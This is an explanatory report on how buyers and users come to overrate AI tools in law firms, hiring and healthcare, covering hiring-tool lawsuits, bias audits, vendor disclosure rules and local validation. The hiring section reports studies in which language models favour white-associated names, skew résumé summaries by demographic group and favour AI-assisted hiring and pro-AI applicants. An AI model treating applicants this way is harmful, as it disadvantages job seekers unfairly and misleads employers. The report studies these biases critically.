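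The evidence for a full loop among law firms is weak. Vendors overstated what their tools could do. At least 41 of the 100 largest US firms were using some form of AI by January 2024, before Magesh and colleagues published what they call the first systematic test of AI legal research tools. But none of these cases shows that a lawyer skipped a check because the firm had bought the tool, or that sales made a vendor more confident. LexisNexis also made a more careful promise after outside testing, a correction that an overconfidence loop would tend to prevent.

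Court filings may make the legal profession look better at catching AI errors than it is. Lawyers also use these tools for contracts, internal memos and advice to clients, where no opponent reads the citations. If a memo misstates a case and the client therefore drops a valid claim, no one may ever discover the error.

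## Hiring tools

Employers almost never find out that they rejected a good applicant, and applicants may not know that software scored their applications. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, cites a survey in which 73% of employers said they used AI in hiring decisions. Half said their tools rejected up to 50% of applications before anyone read them, although "up to 50%" could mean very few.

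### What the tools claim to predict

Some vendors make modest claims about their hiring tools. Workday, a US personnel software company, offers a feature called Candidate Skills Match. The feature extracts skills from a job posting and an application, then labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). A recruiter can check the label by reading both documents.

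Other claims are forecasts. In *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, Kistler and Bhaumik allege that the vendor Eightfold ranks applicants from 0 to 5 by their "likelihood of success". Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that Eightfold allegedly labels people as a "team player" or an "introvert". Such labels help an employer only if the software measures the traits correctly and the traits matter in the job.

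The best way to test a hiring tool's forecast is to score a group of applicants, hire without looking at the scores, and compare the scores with performance a year later. The supervisors who rate performance must not know the scores, or they may rate high scorers too generously. The vendor also has to decide what counts as performance, because a tool may predict who stays for two years without predicting who sells the most.

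Researchers usually report the result as a correlation, *r*, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, then:

share of above-average scorers who become above-average performers = 50% + arcsin(*r*) ÷ 180°

If a hiring tool's scores had a correlation of 0.3 with job performance, about 60% of above-average scorers would be above-average workers. A vendor could fairly say that research supports such a tool, but the other 40% would be below-average workers.

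Testing current employees is quicker, since their performance is already on record. But they all got through the employer's earlier selection process, so they may differ from the applicants the tool will screen.

### Validity, consistency and freedom from bias

A hiring tool is valid if its scores predict what the vendor says they predict. People can easily mistake evidence that a tool is consistent or fair for evidence that it is valid.

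| Property | How to test it | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Compare scores with later job performance | Whether the tool treats groups of applicants fairly |
| Consistency | Score the same person twice | Whether the scores predict anything |
| Freedom from bias | Compare results for different groups, or change only a name | Whether the tool picks good workers |

A tool that advanced everyone with an even application number would be consistent and favour no group, but it would be useless for finding good workers.

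Workday says it tests its products to confirm that they "do not harm protected groups". That claim is about bias, so an employer can't learn from it whether people with a "strong" match do the job better. Workday also says its technology uses only qualifications, not traits such as race, age or disability. But a graduation date reveals a person's approximate age, and a gap in employment may be a sign of illness.

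Even a sound bias test can miss a problem. US regulators have a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. In this invented example, the tool passes for all jobs together but fails for each kind of job:

| | White applicants who advance | Black applicants who advance | Black rate as a share of white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 150% |
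| Office jobs | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 67% |
| All jobs | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 100% |

Sellers reports that Stanford research found a tool can pass an overall audit while systematically screening out Black applicants. New York City's audit law focuses on bias, so an employer can comply without learning whether its tool predicts job performance.

### Early audits of vendors' claims

*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) reviewed what vendors of pre-employment assessments had disclosed about how they built and validated their products. Little was known at the time about how employers and vendors used algorithmic hiring methods in practice. The review looked closely at which training data and prediction targets vendors chose, because a tool trained on supervisors' ratings can learn the supervisors' prejudices.

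The review also found that methods for removing bias from an algorithm can cause problems under anti-discrimination law. A vendor that adjusts scores by race to equalise results may be treating applicants differently because of their race. Because the review relied on disclosures, it could show what a careful buyer could learn, but not how well any product worked.

In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, Rhea and colleagues (2022) tested Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that predicted personality from material such as résumés. They checked whether a person's scores stayed the same when something irrelevant changed, such as the file format or the source of the text. Both products were substantially unstable, and the researchers concluded that neither could count as a valid test.

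Psychologists call this kind of consistency "reliability", which is different from how often a tool is right. It limits how well a score can predict anything:

highest possible correlation with performance = √(correlation between two scores for the same people)

If scores from PDF and plain-text résumés had a correlation of 0.25, neither set could correlate with job performance above 0.5, so an unstable score can still contain some information. But a personality test should not depend on the file format, and a rejected applicant could have got a different score by saving the résumé in another format.

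The audit tested the vendors' own assumptions, not whether personality is measurable or affects job performance, so even a buyer who believed in personality testing had reason to worry. Both products may have changed since 2022.

### Language models that screen résumés

Many recent tests concern general language models, which recruiters can use to summarise or rank applications. A 2024 study by Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington found that models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of cases, according to *BiasLab* (2026). The models never favoured names associated with Black men over those associated with white men. Given the study's age, its figures may not apply to current models.

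A summary can treat applicants differently without ranking them. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examined how candidates' names changed models' summaries of their résumés. In one pair of summaries for a scientist's job, GPT-4o-mini connected one candidate's background with a "collaborative and innovative" environment and the other's with "collaborative and communicative" work. The first scored 0.97 for agency (roughly how much initiative the wording suggests), and the second scored 0.06.

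The pairs in the paper were chosen because their gaps were large. The score also changes so much over a few words that it may exaggerate the difference a recruiter would notice. In an example from another model, Llama, the gap between the same two demographic groups was reversed. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in an average while still affecting individual applicants, and a recruiter who reads one summary cannot see how it would differ under another name.

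Researchers can detect a model's preferences among applicants without knowing how anyone would have done in the job. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) takes 566 real résumés and rewrites only the self-introduction to change how much trust in AI the applicant expresses. The qualifications stay the same, so a consistent preference for one version must come from the rewrite. Because both versions are equally qualified, however, such tests cannot show whether a model recognises better workers.

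### Recruiters who follow biased recommendations

Employers often have a person make the final choice. In 2025, Wilson, Caliskan and colleagues tested whether people would correct a biased tool. They asked 528 participants to choose candidates for 16 occupations, sometimes with recommendations from a simulated AI. The candidates had comparable résumés, but their names and group memberships suggested they were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian.

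*BiasLab* reports that participants chose candidates from each group at equal rates when they worked without AI. When an AI favoured one group, they chose the candidates it recommended up to 90% of the time. In some conditions, the bias affected even people who thought the recommendations were poor.

The 90% figure is the highest in the experiment, not the average. The candidates were about equally good, so participants may have used the AI's advice to break ties. The result therefore doesn't show how often recruiters would reject a clearly stronger applicant. It still suggests that human review is weak protection against bias, because each choice can seem reasonable on its own and the pattern appears only when someone compares many choices.

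### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none of them. One employer rejected him less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m., which he takes as a sign that software made the decision.

The court has answered several legal questions, but has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

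| Question | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Can a software vendor be liable as an employer's agent? | Yes, if the employer delegated hiring functions to it (July 2024) |
| Can applicants sue over a practice that disadvantages older people unintentionally? | Yes (March 2026) |
| Can applicants from outside California use its anti-discrimination law? | They may proceed, because Workday allegedly ran the tools from California (June 2026) |
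| Did Workday's AI score the people who joined the case? | Disputed |
| Did it put older, Black, female or disabled applicants at a disadvantage? | Not decided |

In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin explained why a vendor might need to be liable. She imagined one that knowingly sells a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, without the employers' knowledge. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening, so it seemed that nobody would be liable unless the vendor could be, as the employer's agent.

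Employers also remain liable when they hand hiring to someone else. Sellers quotes a lawyer who advises them to vet vendors "even if they advertise that they're bias-free". Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, recommends that employers monitor their hiring results for each protected group.

Workday holds its customers responsible for the hiring decisions that job applicants are challenging in court. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings from November 10, 2026, in which the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday asked the court to bar applicants from suing as a class and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age discrimination claim. The judge will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

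Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This supports its argument that a rejection doesn't prove the AI was involved. The similar outcomes are weak evidence that the features were fair, because people who join such a lawsuit will mostly report rejections wherever they applied. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants advanced at employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at those that had not. According to Workday, the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include applicants' ages.

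Court filings in the Workday case mention about 1.1 billion applications rejected through the company's software, but that total does not separate the AI's recommendations from decisions recruiters made themselves.

Workday's statements could leave employers unsure who is supposed to validate its hiring tools. Workday told the court that it does not "recommend, screen out, or otherwise assess or predict" applicants' likelihood of success. But its website advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations", and the court found that Workday had not explained the difference. An employer that read the website could assume that Workday had tested whether its recommendations predict performance. Workday could see no need for such a test because it says it doesn't predict applicants' success.

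### Eightfold and HireVue

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold in January 2026 under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that covers credit reports and background checks. They allege that Eightfold gathers data from sources such as social media, scores applicants without their knowledge and gives them no chance to correct mistakes. They also allege that employers typically look only at the highest-ranked candidates.

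According to National Law Review, the plaintiffs need to show that Eightfold compiled "consumer reports" without following the required procedures. They do not have to prove bias. Damages for a wilful violation run from $100 to $1,000, so one such violation for each of 10,000 applicants would cost $1 million to $10 million.

Eightfold denies the allegations and says its platform uses data that candidates share intentionally or that customers provide. In April 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the case. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) summarises its argument that it sells software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency, so the law's duties for such agencies do not apply to it. If the plaintiffs win, vendors like Eightfold would have to let applicants see and correct their reports. Applicants could find a wrong job title or a missing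 qualification, but they still couldn't tell whether a score based on correct information predicted anything.

HireVue, which sells video interview software, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces, though no court had ordered it to. It said that advances in language analysis meant the visual data added little. Outside pressure may also have contributed, since a privacy group had complained about the company to the FTC in 2019. Customers could not learn from the feature's removal whether earlier scores had been wrong or which rejected applicants should be reconsidered.

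### Comparison with human interviewers

Defenders of hiring tools can reply that people are also bad at predicting who will do well. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues reanalysed decades of research and estimated a correlation with job performance of 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions, and 0.19 for unstructured ones. By the earlier formula, about 64% of people who score above average in a structured interview become above-average performers, compared with 56% for an unstructured interview and 50% for a coin toss.

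A tool with a correlation of 0.3 would therefore do better than an informal conversation but worse than a well-planned interview. An employer still needs evidence that its own tool reaches 0.3, and the fact that interviews are weak is not such evidence. Résumé software is also used before the interview, so the fairest comparison is with a person reading the same résumés. Li, Raymond and Bergman made roughly that comparison at one company, and their estimates favoured the algorithms, but these were research models.

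In the Washington experiment, unaided participants showed less bias than those with a biased AI. People in an experiment may take more care to be fair than a recruiter with 300 applications to read. A tool's bias can also affect more applicants than a prejudiced interviewer's, because many employers may use the same software.

### Whether hiring tools create a loop

Recruiters and software could reinforce each other if the software learns from recruiters' choices. Mobley alleges that one Workday feature detects when an employer disfavours candidates from a protected group and then recommends fewer of them. Workday says the feature only connects employers to other companies' AI.

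If a hiring tool learned a recruiter's preferences, she might accept more of its recommendations without any improvement in hiring. For example, she might accept 60 of its first 100 recommendations and 90 of the next 100. The employer could mistake the increase for better accuracy, and the vendor could advertise it. But nobody has shown that this happens with a commercial hiring tool.

Language models may also encourage employers to adopt AI hiring tools. The models tested in *BiasLab* uniformly favoured AI-assisted hiring, and the paper warns organisations not to rely on a language model's opinion when deciding whether to adopt such tools. An employer could get favourable answers from several chatbots and still have no evidence about the product it was considering.

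None of these studies compared employers' or vendors' expectations with a tool's actual validity, so they do not show that either group is overconfident. The main argument for a loop in hiring is that little would correct a mistaken belief about a tool. Employers can rarely tell from their own records whether they wrongly rejected someone, so mistaken beliefs must be corrected mostly by courts and researchers. Courts can force vendors to disclose information, but Mobley's case will be about four years old when the judge considers whether it can proceed as a class action. Researchers can work faster, but Workday says each customer switches on and configures its features separately, so a test of one employer's set-up may not apply to another's.

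## Disclosure: what buyers and users are told

An organisation that can't test an AI tool has to rely on what the vendor discloses about it. Fuller disclosure could correct someone's overconfidence in the tool, but only if that person reads the disclosure, can tell whether it is true and is free to act on it. For example, a nurse who learns that nobody validated an alert may still have to respond to it.

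### Model cards and FactSheets

Many disclosures follow the model card, a format researchers proposed in 2019. In a model card, a developer describes what a model is for, how well it did in tests and where it is likely to fail. The GovAI Coalition, the group of local governments that publishes contract templates, adapted the idea for public buyers. Its AI FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions for vendors, and the coalition keeps a public registry of completed sheets.

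In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues scored 39 completed sheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 sheets getting the top mark. On training data, 22 sheets got the lowest mark, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images".

Reporting on performance was no better. Of the 39 sheets, 21 gave no results, although 18 of those mentioned some kind of metric. Other vendors gave figures of little use to buyers, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of the reported evaluations used public data, so a city could not repeat a test or compare two products on the same cases. One vendor answered the question about performance by citing a 70% to 90% cut in report-writing time, which may be true and useful but does not show how many of the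 reports were correct.

The interviews help explain the gaps. Vendors treated the form partly as marketing, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" that saw it. Some buyers also wanted something close to marketing. A finance specialist in a small city said, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to know how the product would solve the problem.

Vendors also worried that competitors could get their answers through public records requests. Others could not answer because they had built their product on another company's model and knew little about its training. A city with questions about training data may need to ask the company that developed the model instead.

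Kuehnert and colleagues judged how informative the sheets were, not whether they were true. If a vendor left the performance section blank, a buyer could not tell from the sheet whether the product was accurate. In its own review, the coalition mostly checks that vendors have filled in the form.

Kuehnert and colleagues still think the sheets are useful for starting a conversation. One vendor wrote that poor results "totally depend on the use case". A city could reply by describing its use case and asking for results from a similar one. A privacy specialist recalled a vendor that gave imperfect but honest answers because it knew the questions were not a "gotcha".

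This is a reasonable defence of the form, although it works best for buyers with the time and knowledge to ask follow-up questions. The buyer who asks may also be the only one to get better answers, leaving the next city with just the vague sheet. A friendly relationship can make a buyer more confident without producing any test results. Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to base a quality certificate on the sheets alone, and suggest that governments tell each other how their purchases turned out.

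### Why silence persists

Economic theory suggests that vendors should disclose more than this. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument, which economists call unraveling. Suppose four vendors sell tools that are right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. If nobody publishes a figure, buyers expect 75% from each, so the best vendor gains by publishing. Buyers then expect 70% from the other three, so the vendor with the 80% tool publishes too, and the one with the 70% tool follows. Buyers can then infer that the last vendor's tool is less accurate than the others.

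The argument assumes that vendors lose nothing by disclosing, and that buyers can check the figures and treat silence as a bad sign. Vendors who filled in FactSheets feared losing trade secrets, and buyers had no way to check the answers. A vendor with a poor tool could leave the question blank and look much like most other vendors.

Food labels show a similar pattern. According to research that Erlei and colleagues cite, makers of healthy products tend to label them voluntarily while makers of unhealthy ones often don't, and mandatory labels change what people buy. Mandatory disclosure also has side effects. When US healthcare providers had to publish report cards, patients' choices changed, but some providers also became more selective about whom they treated.

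### Do accuracy labels change choices?

Erlei and colleagues tested whether people choose better when they know more about the AI systems on offer. They built a small version of Akerlof's market for lemons, in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad. Each of 330 participants made 30 decisions, ten each on whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. For every decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned money for each right answer.

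Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor. Participants did not know how many were poor, but learned after each decision whether the answer was right. The pool changed every time, so they could not find one good system and stick with it.

Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which was about 90% for every good system and a third of the poor ones, and about 65% for the other poor systems. Like a vendor's benchmark result, a high score was encouraging but did not guarantee good performance in use.

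The table compares what the score could contribute with what it did contribute. The middle columns follow from the make-up of each pool.

| Poor systems out of ten | Right answers from a system picked at random | Right answers from a high-scoring system | Extra right answers per ten decisions when people saw scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

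People who saw the scores did not delegate significantly more or less often. They did better because they picked better systems when they delegated.

The researchers had assumed from earlier studies that people would get about 55% right on their own. With six poor systems, seeing the score could therefore make delegating a better choice than deciding alone, when it would otherwise have been a worse one. With nine, even a high-scoring system was usually wrong, and most people would have done better to ignore the AI. They still delegated about a third of their decisions across the groups with and without scores.

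Participants whose pools contained six or nine poor systems also underestimated that number, and 30 rounds of feedback barely changed their estimates. They were overconfident about the market as a whole, and accuracy scores for individual products did not correct this.

Another group of 30 people saw a data quality rating as well as the accuracy score. Nine of their ten systems were poor, but they could identify the good one with certainty by using both ratings. They almost never chose a poor system, and got about three more answers right per ten decisions than people who saw only names.

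Even so, they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions to a system that was right 90% of the time. As a result, they got about five fewer answers right out of 30, on average. Erlei and colleagues suggest that participants may have overrated their own judgement, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI, but did not test these explanations. Full information corrected participants' beliefs about which system was good, but did not persuade all of them to use it.

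The experiment supports simple labels in one respect. One honest number helped people without technical training to avoid bad products, and they did not have to read a long document. But the label worked because the researchers controlled how many poor systems could earn a high score. If *g* is the share of tools that are good and *f* is the share of poor tools that get a high score, and all good tools get one, then:

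chance that a high-scoring tool is good = *g* ÷ [*g* + (1 − *g*) × *f*]

If 40% of tools are good, and all of them score highly along with a third of the poor ones, a high score raises the chance that a tool is good from 40% to 67%. If every poor tool can also get a high score, the chance stays at 40% and the label is worthless. Vendors can increase the share of poor tools that score highly by choosing which test to quote, so a simple label needs to be based on a fixed test.

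Erlei and colleagues also suggest that light, enforceable disclosure rules may work better than complex, detailed reporting, but their experiment doesn't show this. The fullest disclosure they tested was two ratings, which did far better than the accuracy score alone in the only pool where they compared them. A fair test would give some buyers a label and others a 20-page report about the same products.

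The results probably apply more to buyers than to end users. A purchasing committee can choose among ten products, but a nurse usually has to use the one her hospital bought. For her, a warning about an individual answer, shown when she has to act on it, may be more useful than a rating of the whole product.

### The US rule on source attributes

Since the start of 2025, a US final rule known as HTI-1 (ONC, 2024) has required vendors of certified health records software to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they offer, such as a sepsis alert. These facts, called source attributes, include who developed and funded the tool, what it is and isn't for, what data its developers used to train and test it, and how well it performs. The rule had a wide reach because more than 96% of US hospitals use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency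 Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) says users must be able to reach a plain-language description from within the software, for example through a link. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared this description to a nutrition label. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged clinicians to say "show me the source attributes!" to their managers and software developers.

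Less than two years later, ONC decided to abolish the requirement. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that the new rule, HTI-5, cuts 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revises seven. One change removes the source attributes and developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, so the old duty still applies in early December.

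Nonalgorithmic's commentary *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives ONC's reasons for the change: clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and other federal rules already cover the safety of algorithms. The government expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion, but that estimate doesn't show how much would come from the change to model cards.

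ONC may well be right about clinicians. A doctor seeing a patient has little reason to read how a developer chose its training data, and she can't switch products if she dislikes what she reads. But most public comments on the proposal opposed the removal, and some argued that the real readers were the hospital staff who buy, govern and monitor software. These staff can refuse to buy a product or ask for it to be tested.

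Nobody seems to have measured how often purchasing committees used the source attributes or changed a decision because of them. The share of hospitals that evaluated most of their predictive models for accuracy rose between 2023 and 2024, before the duty took effect, so the rule can't have caused much of the increase.

The vendor wrote the description, so a hospital could not assume that every figure would hold on its own wards, but it could later compare the stated performance with what happened. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their contracts and to ask for them again with each update. A large health system could probably insist on this. A small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may have fewer staff to notice missing information.

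Buyers and users can sometimes learn more from government records than from a vendor's description. Nonalgorithmic contrasts HTI-5 with WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which vendors use AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved about 58% of them, which raised the total to 84%.

These reversals aren't necessarily all mistakes, because a cautious system may be designed to pass doubtful requests to a person. But the figures describe the tool in use, so a model card written before launch could not have contained them. The public learned of them only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

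### New York City's bias audits

New York City places the duty to disclose on the deployer. Since July 2023, the city has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may use this software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the software.

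The law is much more specific than the FactSheet. Auditors must report impact ratios, which are the selection rate for each sex and racial or ethnic group divided by the rate for the group selected most often. This makes two audits easier to compare than two descriptions of "high accuracy". But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

Few employers have published the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

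The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and others could have decided that the law didn't cover theirs because a person made the final choice. An outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. An employer with an embarrassing audit also has a reason to conclude that it is exempt. If employers do this, the published results would look better than the results for all tools in use.

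The city did little to check compliance. The New York State Comptroller's audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (December 2025), reported that the responsible city department received only two complaints between July 2023 and June 2025. The department relied mainly on complaints, but applicants can hardly complain about software they don't know is being used. The department also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

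Even if everyone complied, the law would help applicants more than employers. Applicants could learn from a posted audit whether a tool favours some groups, and might apply elsewhere or consult a lawyer. The employer would still have no evidence that the tool picks good workers.

### The EU's accuracy declarations

The EU's AI Act will require vendors to disclose the accuracy of high-risk AI systems. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and vendors must state that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also explain what could reduce the expected accuracy and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people. Deployers must follow the instructions.

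These duties address several of the ways an accuracy figure can mislead. A vendor that quotes 95% accuracy will have to name the metric, much as Pieces Technologies agreed to do in Texas. If the vendor knows that blurred images lower the score, it will have to say so. The deployer receives the instructions and can compare them with the sales material before buying, if the vendor provides them in time.

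The duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as software for screening job applicants, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Until those dates, vendors have no duty under these articles to declare an accuracy level to buyers of high-risk systems.

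The list of high-risk uses also omits the research tools that law firms buy, though it includes AI that helps judges research the law. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters would therefore not have to declare how often their products misstate cases to lawyers.

Outside checking will be limited even after the duties begin. For most systems on the list, including hiring tools, the vendor assesses its own compliance before selling the product. The Act does not specify what level of accuracy is "appropriate", and a vendor can still choose favourable test cases within the rules. But an inaccurate declaration will be riskier for the vendor than an inaccurate advertisement, because regulators can ask for the technical documentation behind it.

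It is unclear whether a legal duty to disclose produces more candid answers than a voluntary form. Kuehnert and colleagues urge policymakers not to assume so, because vendors would still have the fears that kept their FactSheet answers vague, such as lawsuits and competitors. A vendor's lawyers might list every condition that could conceivably reduce accuracy, which would protect the vendor but not help a hospital work out which conditions matter on its wards.

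### The case for independent certification

A buyer who can't check a vendor's figure could rely on someone who has checked it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue for independent certification of AI systems, based on performance in real use rather than on benchmark scores alone. They think disclosure alone is a poor substitute, because being candid can hurt a vendor and buyers have little reason to believe unverified claims.

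The researchers compared ten existing schemes, ranging from the AI Act to companies' internal toolkits. None required evidence that a system benefits the people it is supposed to serve. They rated only the Swiss Digital Trust Label as a strong signal that buyers can recognise and act on. The ratings are their own judgements, based on public documents, and the paper openly argues for certification.

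Two older schemes could serve as models for an AI certificate. LEED, a rating system for green buildings, awards four levels, and a building can earn one without doing well on every criterion. An AI certificate could work the same way, with a basic level for systems that have sound safety tests and higher levels for those with evidence from long use. SOC 2 is an audit of how well a company protects its customers' data. No law required it, but large customers began to demand it, and suppliers had to comply to win their business.

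Certification could also fund shared tests that would benefit all hospitals but that each would rather leave to others. If buyers demanded a certificate, every vendor would have to get one and would pass the cost on to hospitals in its prices. Some governments are interested. In June 2026, Connecticut's governor signed a law creating a pilot programme for independent organisations that assess whether AI systems meet the state's safety objectives.

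Buyers may not care enough to ask. Papakonstantinou and colleagues concede that many decisions depend on price, convenience or brand, and that a certificate will have little effect unless purchasing rules, insurers or regulators take account of it. They cite a survey of 56 venture capital practitioners in which 73% thought companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 27% felt they had the in-house expertise to judge those practices. A certificate might help such investors, although people who say in a survey that they value responsible AI won't necessarily pay more for it.

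### Who pays the certifier

Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certifiers to have no conflicts of interest with the AI industry, but warn that the industry could still capture them. They recommend public-interest governance, openness about methods and regular checks that different certifiers reach similar verdicts. They do not settle who should pay the certifiers. The applicant normally pays under SOC 2 and LEED. If AI vendors could also choose and pay their certifier, strict certifiers would risk losing customers to lenient ones.

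An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are paid affects what they report. Factories there normally hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when they were actually above it. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported far fewer false passes, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution.

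The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. AI accuracy is also harder to measure than smoke from a chimney, because people can disagree about the right answer. A similar arrangement would still be possible for AI. Vendors could pay a fixed fee into a common fund, which could assign a certifier and have a second one repeat some of the tests.

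### A badge as one more signal

Certification could also contribute to an overconfidence loop. Kuehnert and colleagues found that public agencies often rely on certificates such as SOC 2 as a rough guide to a vendor's practices. SOC 2 concerns data protection, so a vendor can pass even if its chatbot gives residents wrong answers about their taxes. A buyer who treats the certificate as a sign of general quality makes the same mistake as an employer who treats a bias audit as proof that a tool picks good workers.

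An accuracy badge could also mislead if it rests on the same test as the vendor's claim. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that certification would not cost too much because leading developers already produce most of the evidence. Basic-level certification would rely largely on that evidence, which the certifier would verify and put into a standard form. This makes certification cheaper, but the certifier would largely be checking the vendor's tests rather than running new ones.

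Suppose the alert tool from the earlier two-nurse example gets a badge based on the vendor's test, and a nurse's hospital buys it because of the badge. If the nurse already believed the vendor's report, her estimate of the probability that the tool is good should stay at 64%. But if she counts the test, the badge and the purchase as three separate tests, her estimate rises to 85%.

The badge would be of some use to a nurse who suspected the vendor of inventing its results, because the certifier has ruled that out. It would be much more useful if the certifier had tested the tool on new cases from hospitals the vendor did not choose. A certifier could help buyers tell which kind of check was done by stating on the certificate what it measured, who ran the test and where the cases came from. This would be an easy way to point out a shared source, and pointing one out helped people in Enke and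 Zimmermann's experiments.

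## Local testing and monitoring

A deployer can find out how often a tool is right by checking its answers, first on old cases and later on live ones. Hospitals do most of this checking before launch. Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) reports that intake committees and validation studies now exist almost everywhere, but it is harder to learn who checks the same tool 18 months later. In the 2024 hospital survey, more hospitals evaluated the accuracy of their predictive models than monitored them after launch.

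### Local validation on past cases

In a local validation, the deployer runs the tool on its own past cases and compares the answers with what happened. The test can correct the belief that performance figures from the vendor or another customer will hold at the deployer's site. Clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not establish that they will. Hayes (2025) reports that of 903 AI-enabled devices the agency had cleared, only 505 had clinical performance studies available at the time.

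A small test gives only a rough estimate of a tool's sensitivity. In the earlier example, the tool caught 24 of 40 sick patients, a sensitivity of 60% with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. To narrow that margin to five points, the hospital would need about 370 sick patients, which would take more than 9,000 records at the same prevalence.

The records already exist, so the test mainly takes clinicians' time to decide which patients had the disease. A law firm can test a research tool in less time by using questions its lawyers have already answered.

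Testing on old records can also make a tool look more accurate than it would be in use. A nurse may type up at 6 p.m. what she saw at noon, so a test that uses the finished record gives the model information it would not have had in time.

An employer's past cases include only the people it hired. To learn about the others, it could hire a few applicants at random from those the software rejected. In the earlier example with 900 rejected applicants, 20 such hires would include about one good worker if the software were excellent and about 16 if it were useless. The result would be clear, but if the software were excellent, the employer would have made about 19 bad hires to get it. Interviewing the 20 without showing the interviewer their scores would cost less, but it would measure the interviewer's opinion rather than the applicants' work.

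### Silent trials

In a silent trial, like the one at Mass General Brigham, the tool runs on live cases, using only the data available at the time, and its output is hidden, so it cannot affect anyone's diagnosis or treatment. Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, note that this stage has received less attention than algorithm development or formal clinical evaluation.

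A silent trial can reveal a complete failure. In *The silent trial*, Kwong and colleagues (2022) tested a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The team found that the children's ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial cases. The team could repair the model itself, but a hospital that found the same fault in a commercial product would need the vendor to fix it.

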